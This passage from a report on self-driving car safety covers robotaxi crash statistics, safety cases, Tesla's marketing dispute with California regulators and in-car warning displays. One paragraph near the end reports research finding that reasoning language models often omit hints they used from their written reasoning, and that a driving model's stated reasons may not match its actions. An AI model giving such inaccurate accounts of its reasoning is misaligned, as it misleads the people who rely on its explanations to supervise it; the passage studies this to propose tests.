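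Crash figures also miss some of the harm. The Verge Today describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. Passing a stopped school bus does not appear either unless the car hits something. Waymo's comparison also leaves out some crashes, because it includes only those in which something touches its car. It would leave out a crash like the one in October 2025, when a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police data also leave out untouched human-driven cars, but stopping where no person would stop is a typical fault of robotaxis, and the rule excludes some of the crashes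 it causes.

Zipper expects robotaxis to increase total driving, which would offset some of the safety gain. But based on Waymo's injury figures, injuries would rise only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced.

### What Tesla's three million miles can show

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a safety monitor in the car in January 2026. In October it published a safety report that included 3.3 million driverless miles, which Infobae contrasts with Waymo's 271 million. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

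By the formula for zero events, zero crashes are compatible with a true average of up to about 3, well below the 9.1 expected of human drivers. If Tesla's figures are right, its cars had at least two-thirds fewer injury crashes than people would have had. Tesla's estimate for human drivers looks fair. It works out to about 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 3.25 for Austin, where Tesla drove about two-thirds of its miles. The airbag result is weaker, with a reduction of at least 27%, and a single deployment would have made it statistically insignificant. A fleet no safer than human drivers would probably also have hit no pedestrians or cyclists over this distance.

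The report provides no useful evidence about deaths, because the upper bound after 3.3 million miles is about 91 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 80 times the national rate. Tesla's miles also show little about particular conditions. Only 113,000 of them were in rain, and human drivers would be expected to have about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance if rain did not affect the crash rate.

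Most of this evidence was only a few months old. At Tesla's results presentation in July, an executive claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" covered every injury, the upper bound then was nearly 8 injury crashes per million miles, which is higher than the rate for human drivers. By October, a count of zero was meaningful evidence because Tesla had driven more than eight times as far.

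Tesla's earlier record looked much worse. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counted nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, when each car still carried a safety monitor. Jacobs compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, and Fortune (2026) later put Tesla's crash rate at eight times that of human drivers.

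Both comparisons probably exaggerate how much more often Tesla's cars crash than human drivers. A crash between two cars counts once in the human figure that Jacobs used, although two drivers crashed. A comparison with a single fleet has to count crashed vehicles instead, and national figures on Waymo's site give one per 300,000 miles. Federal reports also include bumps that nobody would report to the police. If only 22% of Tesla's nine crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample of other companies, about two would count, and Tesla's cars would have crashed about as often as human drivers. Nobody outside Tesla can check this, because the company withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information. The IIHS researchers could sort Waymo's crashes because their descriptions are public.

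Tesla's mileage is hard to check too. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari reports that the company claimed 10 million miles in December 2026 without saying whether this included supervised driving. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published that November, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) argued that Tesla's robotaxi crashes had risen faster than its miles, and noted five cases where remote staff had intervened. That is one commentator's reading of partial data. Still, a record of zero injuries deserves less trust when only the company has both the crash descriptions and the mileage.

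### The safety case

Crash records are available only after the public has taken the risk, and every software update makes them slightly out of date, so companies need another way to show that a car is ready. Waymo judges new releases with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. It uses crash data to check its earlier judgements.

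The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a company to state its safety claims, explain why each follows from narrower claims, and support each of those with evidence. Someone independent of the development team must then look for gaps. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test.

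Here is a small invented example.

**Claim.** On dry streets with a 25 mph speed limit, the taxi will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at least 20 metres ahead.

At 25 miles per hour, the car covers 11.2 metres a second. If it starts braking half a second after the pedestrian comes into view, it travels 5.6 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 8.9 metres, so the car stops after 14.5 metres, with 5.5 metres to spare. The claim holds if the car keeps to the limit, reacts within half a second and brakes that hard.

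Driving logs show the car keeps to the speed limit. Brake tests with worn tyres and a full load support the braking figure. To test the reaction time, engineers run 300 trials with a dummy and record no late responses. By the rule of three, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as 1 in 100.

The independent reviewer asks whether 1 in 100 is good enough, given how often people step out on these streets, and whether any of the dummies represented a small child or a wheelchair user. She also asks about rain. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 21.2 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and hits the pedestrian. The company must then keep the taxi off wet streets or slow it down, for example to 20 miles per hour, from which it would stop in 14.5 metres. Finally, she notices that the claim does not cover a pedestrian 10 metres away,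 whom the car cannot avoid at 25 miles per hour even on a dry road. The company therefore needs another claim, that the car slows down wherever parked vehicles block its view.

A real safety case contains many claims like this one, on subjects such as sensors, maps, remote staff and maintenance. Under UL 4600, the company should also keep checking its assumptions once the car is in service. In the example, the company would log every reaction slower than half a second, and a cluster of them would undermine the claim before anyone was hurt.

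A safety case can be biased because the people who write it usually want to conclude that the vehicle is safe. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Independent review is supposed to prevent this, but the public can seldom judge how well it works, because companies rarely publish their full safety cases. Waymo describes its approach and has published research behind it, including simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it took the role of the car that had started it, and 82% when it took the role of the other car. Outsiders can see from this what kind of evidence Waymo has, but they can't tell whether its whole safety argument holds.

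### Who checks before the car is on the road

In the United States, no federal official has to approve a new car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards. Most of these standards concern equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, so a car can comply with all of them and still drive badly.

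Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is an example. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 and told NHTSA that it had certified them. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to examine the technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. The query is not a finding that the Cybercab is unsafe. By October, the query was still open and more than 300 Cybercabs were on Austin's streets.

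States can add their own conditions. California still requires Tesla to keep a human driver in its robotaxis, which is why Tesla's October report includes no miles from San Francisco. The federal government does not test a robotaxi's driving before letting it carry passengers, so a passenger should base her trust on the company's record and her state's requirements.

In Great Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle legally counts as self-driving only once the government has authorised it. Before authorising it, the government must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads become safer than they would be without them. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the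 whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or reading messages. It is also much harder to test against, because traffic statistics contain no crash rate for careful and competent drivers, for the same reason that Waymo cannot calculate one for its attentive driver. A company could show that its cars crash 80% less often than the average human and still have no direct proof that they meet the British standard. Officials will have to ask what a careful driver would do in particular situations, such as the street with the parked van, and whether the car does at least as well. They will depend heavily on the company's safety case for the answer, and will need enough expertise to find what it leaves out.

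## Naming, advertising and explaining the system before use

Buyers learn what a car can do from its name, its advertising, a salesperson or a friend, so they already have expectations when they first drive it. Hardly any of them read a safety case or use the fleet's mileage to estimate the risk.

### What drivers infer from a name

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) tested five names for Level 2 systems in a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. The names were Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random and without the brand or any description, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on.

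IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for the other system names. Drivers were also more likely to think every other activity, including texting and reading a book, would be safe with "Autopilot" than with any other system name. Six percent thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names.

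About 800 drivers judged each name, so chance cannot explain a gap of 15 percentage points. But the word alone may not have caused the gap, because Autopilot was already famous in 2018 and some drivers probably answered from what they had heard about Tesla. Buyers have the same associations, so the result is a fair warning about Tesla's use of the name, but it is weaker evidence of how the word would affect drivers of another company's car.

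The survey also found undertrust. Super Cruise checks drivers' gaze with a camera and does not warn them for taking their hands off the wheel, yet at most a third of the drivers surveyed thought doing so would be safe.

Technical vocabulary can confuse drivers too. In the online survey for *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is), with separate ratings for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. Their answers did not match the technical definitions in several cases, so taking a name from an engineering standard does not ensure that drivers will understand it.

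However, names don't predict very well how owners will treat their cars. In a 2022 IIHS survey of 600 regular users, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users, according to Fierce Sensors' *Many US drivers treat their partially automated cars as fully self-driving*. Yet in the survey of names, the name "Super Cruise" had raised much lower expectations than "Autopilot". Super Cruise owners may have learned more from months of driving with their hands in their laps than from the name. The three groups had also chosen different cars, and their attitudes may have differed from the start.

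### What a good or bad introduction does

Most people learn more about a system than its name before they drive, and researchers have varied this information in experiments. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation, 2020) describes one in which 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car received a short training session and then drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a motorway. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and given materials that emphasised convenience and what it could do, while the rest were told it was called "DriveAssist" and given materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and included all the important safety information.

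The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although everyone had been told in training that it would not. On the motorway, this group kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so this was not necessarily misuse. More worryingly, when the system unexpectedly switched off, the AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers more than 130 metres in that time. Many of the differences in belief remained after the drive, and some had grown.

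The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it cannot separate their effects. But it shows that a company can state every limit truthfully and still leave drivers with false beliefs.

Körber and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect at Level 3. They gave 40 people an introduction designed either to raise or to lower their trust, then had them do another task during a 17-minute simulated motorway drive. People given the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and more at the task. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they needed 1.15 seconds longer on average, during which a car at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 35 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with nobody in the other group. If the groups were equal in size, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

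These results do not show that low trust is the right aim. The crucial moment in the simulator came when the car needed help, so the drive could show the harm of trusting the car too much but could hardly show the harm of trusting it too little.

A simulator experiment with adaptive cruise control suggests that companies can be frank about a system's limits without putting drivers off. Researchers divided 51 people into three matched groups and gave one group a realistic description that covered every potential failure, another an idealised description that mentioned none, and the third an incorrect description. Failures did not reduce trust among drivers who had known about them beforehand. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis on the same technology, found that a driver's first mental model has a lasting influence.

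### Why one explanation is not enough

Drivers can forget parts of even a good explanation. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato et al., 2015) studied 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. They read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. As summarised in *Trust in automated vehicles*, their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially. Limits that the manual described but the drivers never encountered on the road disappeared from their mental models.

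The study covered too few drivers, on a single route, to show how quickly other people forget. The pattern is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on a manual. A car that cannot detect a stopped lorry may follow moving traffic perfectly for two months, and the driver may have forgotten the warning by the time a stopped lorry appears. The company or the car itself needs to remind the driver of that limit after the sale.

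Training can also teach the wrong thing. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz and asked them what its assistance features were doing. Half had received a brief explanation of the dashboard icons. Many of the trained volunteers could tell when lane centring was inactive, though they often couldn't explain why it was. Most of the untrained volunteers couldn't tell. Most people in both groups struggled when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. The training had taught volunteers to read the icons, but drivers also need to know what the car cannot detect, such as a vehicle beyond the brow of a hill.

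### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's naming and advertising in 2021. It accused the company in 2022 and amended the accusation in November 2023. The dispute concerned two product names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a claim that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had used these phrases, mainly on its website, from May 2021. Both products were Level 2 systems, so the driver had to supervise all the time.

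After a five-day hearing in July 2025, Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, proposed a decision on 20 November that found Tesla's marketing misleading. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that she thought a reasonable person could take "Autopilot" to mean that the car did not need constant, undivided attention, though she did not find the name plainly false. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Her evidence included surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims.

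Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days (some news reports say 90) to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said he wanted to give the company "one more chance", according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

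Tesla complied, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), published on 17 February, confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would keep its licences. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* reports that Tesla had already gone further in January by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada.

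### How good was Tesla's defence?

Tesla still disputes the finding. On 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV confirmed that Tesla had complied, the company asked a court to reverse the decision and restore its right to use the terms. It mainly argues that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026).

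The AAA Foundation experiment is the best available test of that argument, and its results count against Tesla. The AutonoDrive group had also read an explicit statement of what the car could not do, and many still believed the opposite. Tesla could reply that its owners see their warnings repeatedly, whereas the volunteers had one short lesson. Repetition may weaken the name's effect, but the volunteers' mistaken beliefs persisted after a drive in the car, so we can't assume that repetition removes it.

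Tesla also says that no customer complained and that the DMV has shown no actual confusion. Few complaints would be likely even if many drivers were confused, because ordinary trips seldom expose a mistaken belief. Tesla's point about the DMV's evidence is fair, though. Safety depends on what customers believed after seeing the warnings, and the most direct way to find out would have been to ask a random sample of them.

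Two of Tesla's other arguments are hard to reconcile. In 2024 its lawyers said that "capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, as reported in Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). That implies customers should take the words literally and wait, but the company later argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. Cox rejected the argument about future updates because Tesla had written about its system in the present tense. Tesla also claimed First Amendment protection, which concerns what a state may restrict and has no bearing on what drivers understood.

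In a separate lawsuit by Tesla buyers, a federal court inferred in August 2025 that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read Tesla's own description, and that videos, news and word of mouth reinforced the same message, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case (2025)*. An appeal court has since ruled that the buyers cannot sue as a group, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports. That ruling does not decide whether the statement was misleading, but it illustrates how hard it is to trace a driver's expectations to a single source, which is a good reason to test the combined effect of everything a buyer sees.

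### What the order left in place

California's order removed one name. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted that the new name made the need for supervision clear. Cox had written that clarifying its marketing further would not burden Tesla, but the department did not require this.

The new name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is better because it mentions the driver's job. It is still a poor name for a Level 2 system, because "Full Self-Driving" describes a car that needs no driver and "Supervised" contradicts that. People who only hear the product called "Full Self-Driving" in conversation may never learn that it needs supervision. Neither the IIHS survey nor the AAA Foundation experiment included the new name, so the number of drivers it misleads is unknown, though Tesla could find out at little cost. Changing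 the advertising also cannot undo what existing owners learned from the old names.

Tesla dropped the phrase in China in March 2025, when it renamed the software "Intelligent Assisted Driving" there. In Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, Gordon similarly asked Tesla to brand its cars properly in California, "as they've done in other markets".

### Marketing rules in California, Britain and China

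| Place | What the rule prohibits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Names or marketing that would lead a reasonable person to believe a Level 2 car is autonomous | In force since 2023, alongside the older ban on misleading advertising |
| Great Britain | Using reserved terms to market a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving; marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Passed in 2024; the government aims to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027 |
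| China | Terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance | Ministry instruction to carmakers in April 2025; a draft notice on names and marketing followed in August |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a criminal offence to market a car using reserved terms it doesn't qualify for, or in a way likely to cause confusion about whether it can drive itself. Ministers choose the reserved terms, and in 2025 they consulted on a list that included "self-driving". If they reserve that term, a company could not use "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to sell a Level 2 car to British drivers, even with the word "Supervised" in the name. The confusion offence is broader and could cover a video of a driver with her hands in her lap, even if the video used no reserved term.

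In March 2025, a crash killed three people in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before. China's industry ministry then told carmakers to call such systems "combined driver assistance" and to stop using names that suggested the systems could do more. The draft notice in August, from the ministry and the market regulator, would also restrict names and marketing that lead people to mistake driver assistance for autonomous driving.

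A list of banned words is quick to apply because an official only has to read the advertisement, but a company can evade it by inventing a word that isn't on the list. A rule about what people are likely to believe is harder to evade but slower to enforce. California, for example, needed more than four years from the start of its investigation to get "Autopilot" out of Tesla's marketing. Britain's combination of the two looks the most promising in principle, although its success will depend on how readily prosecutors bring cases about confusion. Those cases would be easier to bring if companies had to test what drivers understand and keep the results.

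### How to write and test a capability statement

A capability statement briefly describes what a system does, where it fails and what the driver must do about it. The evidence on names and introductions suggests the following procedure for a Level 2 feature.

1. **List the failures.** Take them from road tests, crash reports and the safety case. Put first those that could kill someone and that a driver is unlikely to expect.
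2. **Describe each one as the driver will see it.** "A stopped lorry in your lane" is something she can recognise from the driver's seat, whereas "a stationary object outside the radar's classification range" is not.
3. **Say what to do.** Give an action for each limit, such as braking or switching the feature off.
4. **Test it with everything else the buyer sees.** Recruit people who have never used the feature and show them the name, the advertisement and the order page as well as the statement. Ask what the car would do in each situation on the list, and what they could safely do meanwhile. Include situations that the car handles well, to catch undertrust.
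5. **Set the pass mark in advance.** Suppose the company decides that fewer than 5% of drivers may believe that the car will always brake for a stopped lorry. If it tests 300 people, no more than 8 may give that answer before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that it has met the target.
6. **Compare versions.** With about 165 people for each, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 48% and 33% in the survey of names. Smaller differences need more people.
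7. **Watch people drive.** Use a simulator or a test track to check whether those who gave the right answers also keep their eyes on the road and respond in time.
8. **Ask again after two months, and after any update that changes the limits.** Remind drivers of whatever they have forgotten.

Here are two statements for the same invented feature.

A weak description of the system would read, "MotorwayPilot takes the stress out of long journeys by steering, braking and accelerating for you. Drivers must remain attentive at all times. Performance may vary with conditions. See the owner's manual for details."

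A sound explanation for drivers would read: "Lane and Speed Assist steers and controls your speed on motorways, but you are still driving. It may not brake for a stopped vehicle, and it does not react to people or debris on the road. Watch the road all the time, and brake as soon as you see anything stopped in your lane. Switch it off before roadworks and in heavy rain, when it can lose the lane without warning."

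A driver who reads the weak version doesn't learn what to watch for, and the name and opening sentence suggest that there is little to watch for. Every sentence in it could still be true, and a lawyer could point to the second one after a crash. The sound version names the dangerous situations and tells the driver what to do in each. It may still fail the test, for instance if people remember the warning about rain but forget the one about the lorry. The company should then cut the less important warnings or move the lorry warning to the first line. If several rewrites make no difference, the problem may be the name or the advertising, and another warning is unlikely to fix it.

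## Showing the car's limits during the drive

A driver may remember being told that her car can lose track of its lane in heavy rain and still not know whether tonight's rain is heavy enough to cause this. An in-car display or spoken message can help because it can change from minute to minute. It protects her only if the software detects the problem, she notices the message, and she has enough time to act.

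### What the car can show

| What the car shows | Example | What the driver has to do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it perceives | Outlines of nearby vehicles on a screen | Compare the screen with the road and spot what is missing | The car may not brake for a lorry that appears on the screen |
| What it intends | A line along the planned path | Judge the plan before the car carries it out | A plan can look sensible only because the sensors missed a hazard |
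| Why it acts | "Braking for a cyclist" | Check the reason against the road | The reason may be plausible and wrong |
| How confident it is | A row of bars that shrinks in snow | Watch more closely, or take over, as the bars shrink | The software can be confident and wrong |

Designers can show predicted paths together with how uncertain the predictions are. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) studied displays of this kind.

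All four kinds of display take some of the driver's attention. At Level 2, a driver who looks at a screen for two seconds at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 61 metres without watching the road. A display of the car's confidence can be more useful at Level 3, because it can signal when the driver should look up.

Tesla's newest display, "Reality View", mainly shows what the car plans to do. In November 2026 Tesla began giving early-access customers this live picture of the drive, which software generates as the car moves, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla says it lets drivers see and control those plans. Because the picture is generated, it could look just as sharp when the cameras have a poor view, which would encourage overtrust. Tesla could test for this by dazzling a camera on a closed track and asking drivers what they think the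 car can see.

### Displays of uncertainty

*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) reports a study in which 59 Swedish drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group had seven bars on the instrument panel showing how well the car could cope, and the other did not. Drivers with the bars took control faster when they needed to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also reported less trust in the car.

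Beller and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a single symbol to show that the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a greater time to collision (the time left before impact if nothing changes speed or direction) than drivers without it. They also knew more about how the system could fail, yet gave the automation higher trust ratings.

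Both displays improved drivers' behaviour, but reported trust fell in one experiment and rose in the other. A single rating may mix several judgements, since a driver can trust the car's steering less and its warnings more. Helldin and colleagues interpreted the lower trust as better calibration, which is reasonable for a car that struggles in snow, but the faster takeovers are much better evidence that the display helped.

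*Automation transparency* (Kunze et al., 2019) tested a display that showed the car's uncertainty at several levels, also in a simulator. Drivers adjusted where they looked to match the level shown, understood the traffic better before critical situations, and took over more safely. But the display also significantly increased their workload and made them worse at their other tasks. That is a serious drawback at Level 3, where the main attraction is being free to do something else.

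More detailed displays may add to drivers' workload. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested a display that showed how uncertain the car was about each of several functions, which should help drivers to trust some functions more than others. The effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, and less experienced drivers benefited most. Interviews suggested that the extra workload was a major reason the benefits were not greater. *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* (Kunze, 2019) adds that drivers have to look directly at most such displays, so someone absorbed in a film will probably miss a change.

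These displays probably work better in simulators than they would on the road. Experimenters decide when the automation will struggle, so they can make the display accurate, whereas a real car has to estimate its own uncertainty. A short session also gives drivers little time to get used to the display and stop checking it.

In an experiment outside driving, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that showing people how confident automation was in its advice made no difference to their overall performance. When confidence was low, participants rejected more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the correct advice, and they took longer to decide. A driver could similarly take over from a car that would have coped. Showing participants more about the basis of the advice made their decisions more accurate and reduced their workload.

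### Explaining what the car does

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. Before the car braked, drivers heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or neither. Drivers who heard only what the car was about to do drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this version. Those who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings.

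A company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would have picked a less safe version. Telling drivers why the car was braking probably helped because it directed their attention to the road, whereas they could already feel the braking. The experiment tested one kind of intervention with messages that were always correct, so it does not show how drivers would cope with a car whose messages are sometimes wrong.

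*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2020) examines how malfunctions, and telling drivers about them in advance, affect trust. In two simulator experiments, drivers reported several times during an automated drive how much they trusted the car. Trust rose at first, fell after a malfunction, and recovered as the car kept driving without faults. In the second experiment, trust did not fall after the malfunction among drivers who had been told about the system's limits before setting off.

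If those drivers already expected the fault, it gave them no reason to change their minds, and their steady trust may have been well calibrated. But they may instead have taken the fault too lightly. Researchers could tell which from a record of where the drivers looked afterwards, but not from trust ratings.

Companies can now use language models to write an explanation for each situation. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes out its reasoning about a scene as it plans the car's path. Such a system can describe an unusual event that no prerecorded message covers, but it can also give a convincing reason that had little influence on what the car did.

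*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured this problem in general-purpose language models. The researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions were not about driving, but a car's explanations need the same kind of test. Engineers can edit the cyclist out of a recorded scene and run the software again, and if the car still brakes, the cyclist was not the reason. Nvidia's developers gave their model extra training to make its reasoning and actions more consistent, and reported that consistency improved by 37%, so the two had not matched reliably before.

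Wrong explanations also distort people's opinion of the driving itself. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) had 232 people judge simulated drives with accurate or faulty explanations. People rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. This suggests that a fluent explanation may make poor driving seem better, which is the more dangerous mistake at Level 2, where the driver must supervise the car. These results are all ratings, so they don't show whether drivers would supervise a car less carefully when its explanations are fluent.

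### How often a warning is wrong

Every warning needs a threshold, the strength of evidence at which it goes off. Suppose one minute of driving in 1,000 is dangerous because the car cannot cope with the conditions, and that a warning goes off in 95% of the dangerous minutes and 5% of the safe ones.

In 100,000 minutes of driving, or about four and a half years at an hour a day, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe. The warning goes off in 95 of the dangerous minutes and 4,995 of the safe ones, so 95 of the 5,090 warnings, or about 2%, are correct. The driver gets about three false alarms an hour and one correct alarm every 17 or 18 hours.

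If *p* is the share of minutes that are dangerous, *H* the share of dangerous minutes that the warning catches, and *F* the share of safe minutes in which it goes off, then

share of warnings that are right = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Safe minutes outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small *F* produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous minutes. In the table, the strength of the evidence is assumed to follow a bell curve in both safe and dangerous minutes, with the same spread but a higher average in the dangerous ones. Other assumptions would change the numbers but not the trade-off.

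| Safe minutes with a false alarm | Dangerous minutes caught, out of 100 | False alarms while driving | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99 | 12 an hour | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 3 an hour | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | One every 1.7 hours | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | One every 17 hours | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33 | One every 167 hours | 77% |

The best threshold depends on how often drivers respond to warnings. Suppose they respond to 50% of warnings at the 5% setting, 80% at the 1% setting and 95% at the 0.1% setting. They would then respond in about 48, 67 and 55 of the 100 dangerous minutes, so the 1% setting would protect them best. These response rates are invented, and a company can only find the real ones by watching people drive.

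A better detector can catch more danger with fewer false alarms. Adjusting warnings to the surroundings also helps. If one minute in 20 is dangerous in thick fog, the original warning is right half the time there, so a designer could reserve the loudest alarm for such conditions. The car can also use more than one threshold, with a quiet icon for weak evidence and a chime for strong evidence. This has some support from a simulator experiment, in which people did better when a vibrating display showed uncertain information than when it stayed off until confidence reached a set level.

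Drivers may experience even correct warnings as false. If fog blocks the cameras' view on an empty road, the car is right to warn the driver, but nothing happens, and she learns that she can ignore the warning.

A warning can also make silence seem safer than it is. Suppose an attentive driver without a warning would miss 2 of the 100 dangerous minutes. With the warning at the 5% setting, she responds to all 95 alarms but starts looking away whenever the car is silent. If she misses more than 2 of the 5 dangerous minutes that set off no alarm, the warning has made her less safe.

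### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

Changing the threshold cannot help if the software receives no usable sign of the problem. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone to see the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). After four crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry (PE24031) on 17 October 2024 into FSD's performance in poor visibility, covering about 2.4 million vehicles.

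By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes. One, in November 2023, was fatal, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes the victim as a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

An alert is nearly useless if it comes too late for the driver to stop. At 110 kilometres per hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 113 metres to stop. If a stopped vehicle is ahead, the alert has to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach it, and earlier if the driver is looking at a phone.

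Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the software that checks visibility depends on the same cameras as the software that looks for vehicles, glare or dust can make both fail at once. An independent source of information, such as radar, would help. A car can also calculate from its clock, position and heading that it is about to drive into a low sun.

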